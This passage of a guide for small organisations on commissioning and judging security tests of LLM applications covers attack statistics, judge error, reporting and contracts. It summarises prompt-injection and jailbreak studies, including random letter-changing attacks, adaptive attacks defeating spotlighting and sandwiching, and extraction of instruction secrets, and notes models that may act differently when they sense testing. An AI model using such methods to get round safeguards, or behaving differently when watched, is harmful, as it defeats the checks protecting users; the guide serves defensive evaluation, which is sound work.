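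It is still worth repeating each prompt because the same prompt can produce different answers. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and recorded the majority verdict. A single run agreed with that verdict 92.5% of the time and three runs 95%, so the paper recommends at least three. This advice suits an overall score better than a hard gate, because a prompt that produces a dangerous reply in 5 of 20 runs has a safe majority verdict, yet one in four clients who sent it would get a dangerous reply.

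Some failures are too rare for any affordable test to rule out. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of an unsafe output that occurs once in a million replies. Ruling it out would take about three million clean attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states this limit as a theorem. For any maximum number of attempts, there is a failure rate below which a clean result is no longer informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. If the tester also counts borderline replies as failures, failures become more common and a test of practical size may detect them.

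The theorem assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. A model that infers it is being tested might adopt one cautious policy for the whole session. That policy would then shape all 1,000 attempts, and another 1,000 would reveal little more about how the model behaves with real users. A small team can reduce this risk by making its tests look ordinary. For example, it can give a fake client a rare but plausible surname, which is as easy to find in a log as "Test User 7" but less obviously fake to the model.

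### What happens over a thousand tries

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how attack success grows with the number of attempts. The study used 159 harmful requests, three automated attackers, two models and two judges. One attacker only changed letters and capitalisation at random. Against GPT-4.1-mini, it succeeded on 93% of the requests within 1,000 tries, according to one of the judges.

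The researchers then asked whether 100 tries per request could predict the result of 1,000. The obvious method is to estimate each request's success rate, p, from the 100 tries and use 1 − (1 − p)^n to calculate the chance of at least one success in n tries. This predicted 77% for the case above, but the method fails because it assumes that a request that failed all 100 times can never succeed. By the rule of three, such a request could still succeed up to 3% of the time, and at that rate it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 tries.

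Feng and colleagues instead fitted a curve to how success rates varied between requests. Under their model, the share of requests that an application still resists after N tries is proportional to N^(−a), where the tester estimates a from the data. If a is 0.3, each tenfold increase in tries cuts that share by about half, so an application that resists 40% of requests after 100 tries would resist about 20% after 1,000. Across 12 combinations of attacker, model and judge, this method missed the true result by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method.

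The best attack depended on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random letter changes did worse than a specially trained attacker on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth. A provider that tries each attack once may therefore recommend defences against the wrong attack.

The models in this experiment are old and the requests were generic, so its percentages don't apply to a housing assistant in 2026. The full 15,900 attempts are also more than most small deployers can afford, but the prediction sometimes worked with fewer. In one combination, 10 tries per request (1,590 attempts) predicted a success rate of 93.05% after 50 tries, and the true figure was 93.3%.

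### Attackers who learn from failure

The calculations so far assume that p stays constant, but an attacker who studies each refusal and changes the next message can raise p during the attack.

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the success rate can depend on how attempts are chosen. Of 10,000 attempts against Llama-3-70B that combined requests and tactics at random, 876 succeeded (8.8%). Of another 10,000 against the same model, chosen by a program that learned which combinations worked, 4,500 succeeded (45%). The same judge scored both sets.

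The best-known evidence on defences is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, most of them from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and universities, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of attacks. The new attacks were developed by repeatedly proposing some wording, testing it and building on whatever came closest to working. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

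Two of the defences are simple enough for a web supplier to install. Spotlighting marks some of the text so that the model can tell trusted instructions from outside material, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, while adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while human participants in a contest with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded in all of them.

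Nasr and colleagues were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take, so they gave their attackers generous computing power and sometimes access to the detector's confidence scores. A casual visitor to a charity's website has neither, so the study doesn't predict how often such a visitor would succeed. It does show that a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of how a defence would hold up against a determined attacker. In the researchers' words, a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

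A later paper, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), found a smaller but still large gap. It averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each defence. On one small model, the average rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

#### How long an attack has to last

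*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) measured how long defences last under repeated attack. The researchers hid three secrets in a model's instructions and let an adaptive attacker send ten messages per round. After 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, none of the five defences that relied on prompts or input screening had broken completely, although all had leaked something. When the attacks continued, screening of users' messages broke in round 39, extra security rules in round 49, and the most durable defence, a form of sandwiching, in round 277.

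The attacker usually spent many rounds getting little or nothing and then obtained all the secrets in a single round. A tester who stops after 250 attacks therefore cannot treat slow progress as evidence that the defence will last.

The one defence that never leaked was an output filter, ordinary program code that blocked any reply containing text from the instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the scoring program also searched for exact copies of the secrets. A password spelled out with hyphens between the letters would have passed the filter and not been counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues also claim that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, but a combination of several such defences protected all three secrets through 5,000 attacks. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells testing.

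#### The newest results

By autumn 2026, some new models resisted almost all known prompt injections. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether that resistance would hold against better attackers. They built 100 scenarios in which an attacker tries to make a model call an irrelevant tool, such as a health tracker during a tutoring booking. Sixteen AI agents worked on each scenario in eight teams, shared notes and had up to 320 tries.

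Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios when weaker Gemini models ran the attack with 150 tries each. A tester using the rule of three might have concluded that such an attack would succeed in at most 3% of scenarios. When Gemini 4 Argon itself ran the attack, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 within 320. The 3% limit was valid only for the weaker attackers.

Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted attack in only one of 100 scenarios at the full budget. A small deployer that rents one of these models to save money should assume a capable attacker can redirect it.

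Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's additional defences for these tests, so the results are for the models alone. In a separate test of Gemini 3.6 Flash with those defences on, a version of their attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. That test used a different attacker and scenarios with openly malicious goals, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the defences.

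Defences outside the model, such as code that checks each action against a fixed policy, may hold up better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing them against an attacker who knows the policy, and leaves open whether they will withstand such an attacker. A small deployer still has good reason to use these checks, but a provider should not describe them as proven.

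A test report needs to describe the attacker as well as give the number of attempts. Sending 200 fixed prompts from a public library is a very different test from having a specialist send 200 messages and change tactics after each refusal, even if neither test produces a failure.

### When the judge is wrong

An LLM judge, the model that grades the replies, can miss real failures or flag harmless replies. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless replies it passes. Even a good judge can produce a misleading report when real failures are rare.

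Suppose a provider makes 500 attempts, of which 10 (2%) cause real failures and 490 produce harmless replies. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity correctly flags 9 of the 10 failures, but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless replies, or about 25. The report therefore lists about 34 failures, of which only 9 are real, and gives a failure rate of about 7% instead of 2%.

Some judges are less accurate. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compared three judges with human labels on 300 conversations and chose the best one, which still flagged about 12% of harmless replies and missed about 15% of violations. In the example above, that judge would produce about 67 flags, of which 8 or 9 would be actual violations.

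A standard formula can correct the overall rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to accuracy, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the version for failures:

True rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is 100% minus the specificity, so here it is 5%. The formula gives (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), which is 2%, the right answer.

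The tester has to estimate the judge's error rates, and small mistakes in those estimates can greatly change the corrected failure rate. An estimated false-alarm rate of 4% gives a corrected failure rate of 3.1%, while 6% gives 0.8% and 7% gives an impossible negative rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If a judge catches 60% of failures and flags 40% of harmless replies, the formula divides by 0.2, which magnifies any error in the flagged share fivefold.

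For a small test, reading the flagged replies is easier. Reading all 34 at two minutes each takes just over an hour and removes the false alarms. It doesn't find the one failure that the judge missed, which is among the 466 passes. A reviewer who reads 50 of those passes has about an 11% chance of finding it. If a single failure would breach a hard gate, someone should read every reply unless a text search can reliably detect the failure.

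*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises testers to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. Its general guidance is useful, but the document excludes red teaming and the interpretation of results. A representative sample also contains few examples of a rare failure. If 2% of replies fail, a sample of 50 would contain about one failure, so a tester should add some replies that are known to be bad. Even if the automated scorer catches all 30 wrong eviction deadlines that an adviser has written to test it, its miss rate could still be almost 10%, by the rule of three.

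*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges also become less reliable when the replies come from jailbreak attacks or an unfamiliar model. It warns that an attacker who generates many candidates can accumulate false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe application has about a 92% chance of being flagged at least once in 50 tries. A provider that counted any flag as a success would report that figure as its success rate.

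### Comparing two success rates

Suppose two providers test the invented charity's assistant, and one reports an attack success rate of 4% while the other reports 34%. They may have found the same weakness. If each try succeeds 4% of the time and the second provider counts a goal as achieved when any of ten tries works, its figure will be 1 − 0.96^10, or about 34%.

Two rates are comparable only if both tests had the same goals, counted tries in the same way and used a judge that was equally accurate on both sets of replies. Comparing two applications also requires attackers with the same skill, knowledge and time. Chouldechova and colleagues found well-known studies that did not meet these conditions. In one, a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%, but that study's researchers had sampled 392 replies per request for the new attack and counted the best, while sampling only one per request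 for the older attack. An attack that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone could achieve by sending 160 unmodified requests to an old Llama model 50 times each, with its replies set to vary widely. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 specialised jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the jailbreak's apparent effectiveness may have come from repeated attempts.

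*The Great Pretender* (2026) considers a stricter rule, which counts an attack as successful only if every try works, rather than if any try does. An attack with a 20% chance per try has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten tries, but only about a one in ten million chance of working all ten times. The stricter rule shows how dependable an attack is, but a deployer who used it to measure safety would greatly underestimate the risk. For a leak, where one success does the damage, it makes more sense to count an attack as successful if any try works.

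The goals also need checking. The 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. An application that answered the other nine might look dangerous in a report without having done anything clearly wrong.

Using the same judge for both applications doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two applications, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. Yet it reports success rates of 60% for the first and 46% for the second. This can happen if, for the first application, the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of harmless replies, while for the second it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%. Longer or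 more unusual replies from one application might be enough to cause such a difference. The remedy is to check the judge against human verdicts separately for each application.

Even a fair comparison may include too few attempts to show whether two failure rates differ. *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, found 6 safety failures in 72 cases (8.3%) under one set of instructions and 1 in 72 (1.4%) under another. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points, so the data are also compatible with no difference. The paper reports the counts and the interval, and describes the result as a hypothesis for further work. A provider that reported "six times as many failures" from the same data would mislead readers, even though the ratio is correct.

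### What a report may say

One demonstrated failure is enough to report a flaw. For example, if the tester can show that one client saw another's eviction notice, the report may state that the application leaks private data, whether it took 5 attempts or 5,000 to find the leak. Claims of safety depend on the number of attempts, so they should state that number, along with the kind of attack, the number of different inputs, the version of the application and the person or program that judged the replies.

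An acceptable statement about the invented charity's uploads would be: "The testers submitted 30 documents containing hidden instructions to the June version of the assistant, three times each. It never followed the instructions. The testers did not adapt the documents after seeing the replies. This result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5% for documents of this kind, and a more skilled attacker might succeed more often." The 9.5% figure is cautious because it counts the three runs of each document as one attempt.

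The table gives wording to use when the attempts are independent and test a single risk, and someone has checked the judge's verdicts. The percentages apply only to attacks like those in the test.

| Result | A report may say | A report may not say |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 30 | "We found no failures in 30 attempts. The rate could still be as high as 9.5%." | "The application resists prompt injection." |
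| No failures in 50 | "The rate for attacks of this kind is probably below 6%." | "The failure rate is 0%." |
| No failures in 200 | "The rate for attacks of this kind is probably below 1.5%." | "The application is at least 99% safe." |
| No failures in 1,000 | "The rate for attacks of this kind is probably below 0.3%." | "An attacker would not succeed." |
| No failures in 10,000 | "The rate for attacks of this kind is probably below 0.03%." | "We have ruled out failures that occur once in 10,000 attempts." |
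| One failure in 200 | "We found one failure and describe it below. The rate could be as high as 2.3%." | "The application passed 99.5% of tests", with no description of the failure |
| No failures with a fixed list, at any size | "The application resisted these known attacks." | "The application is secure against adaptive attackers." |

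## Choosing a provider and writing the contract

Suppose two firms test the invented housing-advice charity's assistant, which has a weakness that each attempt has a 1% chance of exposing. A firm that makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance of finding it, compared with 26% for a firm that makes 30. If both miss it, both will report that they found nothing, and the director cannot tell which firm tested more thoroughly unless the reports describe the attempts. A small buyer therefore has to protect itself mostly before the work starts, by choosing the firm carefully and writing down what the firm must deliver.

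### What poor information does to a market

Testing is often what economists call a credence good, a service whose quality customers cannot judge even after they have received it. Before paying, the buyer sees a website and a demonstration, and afterwards a report, which doesn't show the faults the tester missed. If an attacker finds one of those faults a year later, the provider can say that the technique was new or that somebody had changed the application.

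In a 1970 paper about used cars, the economist George Akerlof showed how buyers' inability to judge quality can drive good sellers out of a market. Suppose a careful test costs a firm $9,000 and a shallow one costs $1,500. Buyers would pay $12,000 for careful work and $2,000 for shallow work, but they can't tell which they are getting. If they think half the firms are careful, they will offer at most the average, $7,000. At that price, a careful firm would lose $2,000 on every job, so it leaves the market or switches to shallow tests. Once buyers realise that only shallow tests remain, they offer no more than $2,000.

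Real markets rarely go that far, because some buyers are experts and firms want to keep their reputations. But the problem is familiar even in conventional penetration testing, a much older trade. CREST, a non-profit that has accredited testing firms since 2006, complains in its guidance *CREST Defensible Penetration Test* (2023) that buyers and providers use the same words differently, so buyers often get something other than what they expected. It calls the result "market failure".

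AI security is even harder to shop for. In *A Field Guide to the AI Security Market*, Zeltser (2026), who helps maintain a catalogue of these products, observes that vendors name products after their ambitions and can use the same demonstration for several sales pitches. In *Five Questions to Answer Before Buying an AI Security Product*, Zeltser (2026) describes a common trap in which a product sold as "AI security" uses AI to protect an ordinary network. Buyers can spot this by asking which asset the product protects. The invented charity needs a firm that will test its assistant, not one that will use AI to monitor its office network.

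Firms don't agree on the names of the services either. The security firm 7ASecurity, unlike usd, treats AI red teaming and penetration testing as different services. Its *How to Choose Between AI Red Teaming and an AI Security Assessment* (2026) describes an AI penetration test as looking for every possible weakness, and AI red teaming as imitating one targeted attack to see whether the client detects it and responds. A charity with 12 staff has no security team to test, so if it asked 7ASecurity for "red teaming", it would be ordering the wrong service.

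### OWASP's criteria

OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria*, published in February 2026, divides AI applications into simple and advanced systems and sets out what a provider should be able to do for each. Simple systems include customer chatbots, internal assistants and applications that answer from a store of documents. According to Help Net Security, a provider should test these through long hostile conversations, pose as different kinds of user, and try to make the system retrieve or favour the wrong passages. It should also repeat its attacks, since many models behave differently between sessions.

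Testers need further skills for advanced systems, which act through tools or divide work among several agents. They should send malformed requests to tools and check whether an ordinary user can get an agent to use an administrator's tool. They should also plant instructions in an agent's memory and check whether these take effect in a later session or spread to other agents. A provider that starts every test with a blank conversation can't find planted instructions that persist or spread in this way.

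OWASP's guide recommends measurements that a buyer can connect to a particular risk. For a simple system, these include the jailbreak success rate, how often attacks get past the filters, how often the application invents answers, and how serious any leaks are. For an advanced one, they include how often the application uses the wrong tool or makes an unsafe request. The guide also warns against scores whose calculation the provider won't explain.

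It also calls for results that others can reproduce, with logs detailed enough to replay a multi-step attack. Since a replayed attack may not work every time, a provider should also report how many times it repeated the attack and how often the attack succeeded.

Buyers should expect the provider to say specifically how long it keeps prompts and replies, who can see them, how it separates them from other clients' material, and whether it passes them to the companies whose models it uses.

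Help Net Security lists the guide's signs of a strong provider:

- It has found faults with tests designed for one client, as well as with standard attacks.
- A person verifies every serious finding.
- Its reports explain what each fault could do to the client's business.

A weak provider passes off a stock library of jailbreaks as its own work, promises one-click testing or complete coverage, or checks the model's text output but not its tool use.

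#### Three objections from usd

usd, which sells manual testing, published a critique a few days after the guide appeared. It considers the two classes too coarse, because a supposedly simple chatbot may handle sensitive data, connect to internal systems or trigger actions. This is partly right. OWASP already treats an application that calls tools as advanced, so the invented charity's assistant would land in the correct class. But an assistant that read eviction notices and could not book anything would count as simple, although a leak could do its clients great harm. A buyer should describe the worst thing its application could do and let the provider propose tests for that, whatever the class.

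usd also objects that the guide gives automated tools too much prominence. The criteria as Help Net Security summarises them don't favour tools alone, since a provider with nothing but a scanner would fail on human verification and on tests designed for the client. And a small deployer needs automation more than a bank does, because it can't pay people to try every variation by hand. What survives of the objection is a point about spending. The charity can run promptfoo itself, so it should spend its outside budget on what the scanner does badly.

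The strongest criticism of the guide is that it neglects the surrounding system. usd points out that an AI application usually sits inside a website or mobile app and depends on ordinary databases and permissions. A provider could satisfy most of OWASP's criteria without looking for a fault like the outdated video component that Microsoft's testers found. OWASP covers conventional testing in its separate testing guide, so a buyer who works only from the vendor criteria should add a question about it.

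### What an accreditation shows

Until August 2026, buyers had no independent way to check whether a provider understood the AI it was testing, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*. That month, CREST opened an accreditation called Security Testing of AI. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reports that CREST examines a firm's expertise, staff, methods, quality controls and tools, and the evidence for its conclusions. The standard covers the whole system, including retrieval, memory, tools and any software that acts on the model's output, which addresses usd's complaint about the model's surroundings. Applicants must also hold CREST's accreditation for ordinary penetration testing, or apply for both together.

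Buyers can easily confuse it with the accreditation CREST introduced in July for firms that use AI responsibly in their own penetration tests (Simpson, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* names the first ten firms to receive it, but this badge does not show that any of them can test a chatbot. Journal of Cyber Policy's *CREST introduces a staged pathway for advancement to globally-recognised CREST cybersecurity accreditation* describes "Pathway" status as a stage on the way to accreditation. A firm starting at the lowest level has up to four years to complete the pathway.

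A firm without the August accreditation may still be good, because the scheme is only a few months old and a two-person company that specialises in language models may never have needed accreditation for testing networks. Accreditation also does not guarantee a thorough test, because CREST lets the buyer and the provider decide the scope. Its main value to a small buyer is that accredited firms accept CREST's code of conduct and an independent complaints process.

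### Ten questions for a provider

OWASP wrote its criteria for security chiefs and procurement departments. A charity director can cover the same ground in a half-hour call.

| Question | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| What worries you most about our application? | "Anyone can upload a file, and the assistant can make bookings." | "Jailbreaks. They're the number one threat." |
| Which attacks will you write for us? | "We start with a standard set, then write our own for your upload form." | "Our library has 50,000 attacks." |
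| What do you do when an attack fails? | "We study the refusal and try something else, often over a long conversation." | "We record a pass." |
| How will you know what the assistant did, as well as what it wrote? | "We'll need your logs and a view of the test calendar." | "We read its replies." |
| Who tests the ordinary software around the model? | "My colleague does", or "We don't, so you'll need someone else." | "The model is where the risk is." |
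| Who will do the work, and what similar application have they tested? | Two names, and a former client to telephone | "Our world-class team." |
| Who checks that a reported failure is real? | "A person repeats every serious one and reads some of the passes." | "Our AI judge is 99% accurate." |
| May we see an old report, and how did you calculate its scores? | A report without the client's name, with counts and examples | A grade out of 100 and a secret formula |
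| Where will our data go, and when will you delete it? | The names of the companies that receive it, and a date | "Everything is encrypted." |
| What won't we know when you've finished? | "Whether other languages are safe, and whether a better attacker would get in." | "Nothing. We cover everything." |

Because a salesperson can learn the good answers, the director should give most weight to the old report and the telephone call to a former client, which are hard to fake. It also helps to give two or three firms ten minutes each with the assistant and then ask them the first question. A firm that knows the work will usually notice the upload form.

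Some bad answers don't rule a firm out. A firm that doesn't test ordinary software can still be the right choice for the upload form if another firm or the web supplier checks the rest. But a firm should be ruled out if it refuses to say who receives the data or promises complete coverage, which no amount of testing can deliver.

### The contract, clause by clause

Buyers should read a provider's standard terms before any testing begins. For example, the *Terms & Conditions* of Pentest Limited, a British firm, take effect when testing starts, even if the client has not signed the acceptance form. Laws on liability and data differ between countries, so a lawyer should look over the final contract. Some charities can get this legal review for free.

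#### Scope, hours and people

The scope clause determines what the buyer has bought. QinetiQ's *Terms and conditions* (2024) defines the service as the testing set out in a written specification, which covers the work, the method and its limits. If the specification doesn't mention the upload form, the client isn't entitled to a test of it. The invented charity should attach its one-page scope to the contract, including the list of what nobody will test.

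Before the parties agree on a scope, CREST's guidance requires the provider to describe how someone could attack the system. They may then choose to test the whole system or a single function, such as the code that decides what each user may see. If the provider cannot cover the agreed scope, it must tell the client and document the gap in the report. CREST also expects both the scope and the report to include the client's goals. A goal such as "find out whether an uploaded document can change our advice or make a booking" is more useful than "check that the AI is secure".

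A fixed price with no stated hours lets the provider finish early. The contract should state how many hours will go to preparation, attacks, writing up and a retest. It should also name the testers and allow substitutes only if the client agrees. CREST requires the report to identify the people who scoped and carried out the test and to list their qualifications. It recognises examinations for testers only if they include a practical laboratory test. But the qualifications listed in its 2023 guidance concern networks, websites and other conventional targets. A tester may hold several without ever having attacked a language model, so the client should also ask for an example of relevant work.

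#### Authorisation and client data

The provider needs the same written permissions as the charity's own testers, including those from the web host and other suppliers. These permissions belong in an appendix to the contract.

This clause should also cover the provider's own use of AI. Simpson reports that 69% of penetration-testing firms already use AI, and that 85% expect clients to ask for more openness about how they use it. If a provider wants to run an AI agent, the contract should require the same precautions as in the charity's own tests, with the agent's connections to other systems blocked and a person supervising it.

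The safest way to handle client data is to withhold it. Testers can work on a staging copy with fake clients, so they don't need real documents such as eviction notices. If some real data is unavoidable, the contract should state who may see it, which outside companies will process it and when the provider will delete it, and should forbid the provider to train models on it. The provider should take the same care with its list of the charity's weaknesses. The *CHECK Scheme Standard* from Britain's NCSC requires firms in the scheme, which covers tests of government systems, to keep a current Cyber Essentials Plus certificate for their relevant systems. A British charity can ask for the same certificate. Elsewhere, ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, serves a similar purpose.

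#### Evidence, a retest and the right to share

The contract should entitle the client to the prompts, replies and logs behind every finding, in a form its web supplier can open. LLMSVS's *Assessment and Certification*, part of an early OWASP draft, calls for reports to cover the tests the application passed as well as those it failed, and for testers to keep scripts for repeating the failures. CREST requires the provider to supply logs if the client asks. A buyer has the most influence before it pays, so the charity might hold back a third of the fee until this material arrives.

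CREST's minimum contents for a report include advice on fixing each fault but not a retest, so the buyer should write one into the contract. A workable clause gives the buyer 60 days to make repairs, after which the same testers repeat every failed test and issue an updated report. Without this clause, checking one repair may cost as much as a new engagement. The provider can reasonably limit the retest to a set number of hours.

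The charity will need to show the full report to its web supplier, which has to fix the faults. It may also want to show it to its insurer, a funder or other charities that use the same software. The contract should allow all of this without a further fee. A provider has good reason to object if a client publishes working attacks, or quotes "no serious failures" and leaves out the exclusions. A fair compromise is to let the client publish a summary that states the scope and what was not tested.

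#### Liability and insurance

A liability cap is the most a provider must pay if its carelessness causes a loss. If the cap equals the fee, a firm that charges $1,500 and leaks the charity's client files owes at most $1,500, which might not cover the cost of writing to everyone affected. The charity should ask for a cap tied to the provider's insurance. If a small firm refuses to risk a large sum for ten hours' work, the charity can accept a low cap for missed faults, which no tester can rule out, and insist on a higher one for leaked data and damage outside the scope, both of which the firm can avoid.

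Professional indemnity insurance pays claims against a firm for negligent work. A promise to pay $500,000 is worth little if the firm has no policy and few assets. The charity should take ten minutes to ask for the certificate, which is free, and check that it names the right company, covers security testing, and will stay in force until after the retest.

### What carries over from the rules for banks

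The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes certain large financial firms undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate likely attackers on live systems. Article 27, as the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces it, requires testers to hold a certification or follow a formal code of conduct. They must also carry indemnity insurance and provide an independent report on how they manage risk and protect the client's secrets. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) adds detailed rules for choosing testers.

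None of these requirements binds a charity, and many would be absurd for one. The active attack alone should last at least 12 weeks, which would be 1,440 hours for three people working full time, while the hypothetical charity can afford ten. But several of the requirements cost a small buyer nothing.

| Rule for banks' testers | Version for a small deployer |
|---|---|
| Five references from earlier tests | Two former clients to telephone, at least one with an LLM application |
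| A manager with five years' experience and two testers with two years each | One named person who has tested something similar |
| Indemnity insurance that covers negligence and misconduct | The same, for a smaller sum |
| At least 12 weeks of attacks | Hours fixed in the contract |
| Secret tests on live systems | Announced tests on a staging copy |
| Secure deletion of captured passwords and safe disposal of other data | The same |
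| A mechanism that halts the attack outside the agreed scope or dates | Test accounts and access keys that expire on the last day |
| No unauthorised disclosure of the results | The same, with the client free to share them |

The experience rule also works poorly for small organisations because hardly anybody has spent five years testing products like ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. A buyer who insisted on five years would get a manager whose experience was with networks instead.

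In exceptional circumstances, the regulation allows a bank to hire a tester who lacks one of the required qualifications, references or insurance policies, if the bank takes measures against the added risk and records them. A charity can do the same with a skilled volunteer who has no insurance, by restricting the volunteer to a staging copy with fake client data and recording the reason. The regulation also allows several institutions to share a test. One of them handles the documents and monitors the work, while each still assesses its own risks. Ten charities that buy a test of their common booking software could organise it in the same way.

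### Prices, and what a cheap offer can contain

Few providers publish prices. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists six commercial platforms and found prices for only one, Enkrypt AI. The most detailed figures for manual work come from Cabirou (2026), whose *AI Red Teaming Cost & ROI* gives ranges in Australian dollars for a market in which his own company, Aona AI, competes. At the high end, BAUER GROUP's *RTS (EU) 2025/1190* puts a bank's test at €150,000 to €500,000 over 9 to 14 months, but gives no basis for the estimate. BAUER GROUP has to cooperate in such tests but does not have to commission them.

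| Service | Published price | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI's two paid plans | $149 and $1,499 a month | Agent Security Index |
| Continuous testing by software and people | AU$3,000–15,000 a month | Cabirou |
| One engagement of two to four weeks | AU$15,000–80,000 | Cabirou |
| Threat-led test of a bank | €150,000–500,000 | BAUER GROUP |

Cabirou's lowest price for an engagement works out at about AU$188 an hour if one person works full time for two weeks. A quotation that gives only the number of weeks doesn't show how many people will work or how much of their time they will spend. His argument for spending the money is weaker than his pricing information. He compares an unsourced average engagement price of $30,000 to $50,000 with an average cost of $4.88 million for an "AI-related" data breach. The second figure is IBM's 2024 average for data breaches of every kind, and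 it is almost no help in estimating what a leak would cost a charity with 12 staff.

The outside tests in Singapore are a better comparison for a small buyer. At $150 an hour, many would have cost $7,500 to $15,000, including the deployer's staff time.

A subscription's monthly price is low beside these figures, but $149 a month comes to $1,788 a year, more than the invented charity's whole budget for outside help, and somebody still has to read the results. Ownership changes are another reason to avoid a long commitment. Agent Security Index reports that larger companies have bought two of the six platforms and have agreed to buy a third. A buyer should prefer to pay monthly and make sure it can export its raw results.

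A provider can honestly offer a test for $500, but should describe it as a scan with known attacks. At $150 an hour, $500 pays for 3 hours and 20 minutes of work. The provider might spend an hour connecting a scanner, half an hour running it, an hour reading 30 flagged replies and 50 minutes writing them up. That leaves no time to design attacks for the client, test uploads and tools, or retest. Some providers can do more for the money because they are training students, have a subsidy or have already tested the same product for another customer. The buyer should ask which of these applies.

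A buyer can spot a dishonest offer by working out the hourly pay it implies. Suppose one firm offers the invented charity 10,000 prompts for $900, with every reply "reviewed by experts". At two minutes each, reading the replies would take 333 hours, so the experts would earn $2.70 an hour. A second firm offers ten hours of a named specialist's time for $1,500. The charity has already run a scanner, and even an honest test with 10,000 stock prompts would mostly repeat the scanner's work. The charity therefore hires the specialist, who will spend one hour on the scope and the logs, six attacking the upload form and the calendar, one and a half writing up the results, and one and a half on the retest.

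## What a finding must contain and how to check it

The specialist hired by the fictional housing-advice charity has an hour and a half to write up her results. She should report each failure as a finding, which describes the failure and includes the evidence someone else needs to reproduce it. The director cannot judge the attack itself, so he or she has little to rely on except that evidence.

People who maintain open-source software have long experience of this problem, because strangers keep sending them reports of faults.

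### Reports that turned out to be wrong

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions. According to Willison (2025), by May 2025 he had yet to see one valid security report made with the help of AI. Two months later, in *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) complained that such reports were exhausting the project's team. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) examines one that attributed a crash to a function that did not exist. The crash never happened, and the debugging session that seemed to prove it was made up.

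curl tried asking reporters to declare whether they had used AI. LWN, a news site about Linux, reports that this worked for three or four submissions, after which people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because anyone could open a new account. At the start of February 2026 the project closed its bug bounty, the scheme that rewarded people for finding flaws.

The reports then improved, and by April Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, no longer considered invented reports a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them described a confirmed vulnerability, a share at least as high as before the flood of invented reports. The share describing real bugs with no effect on security had also grown. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told him they saw the same trend, though he calls his poll unscientific.

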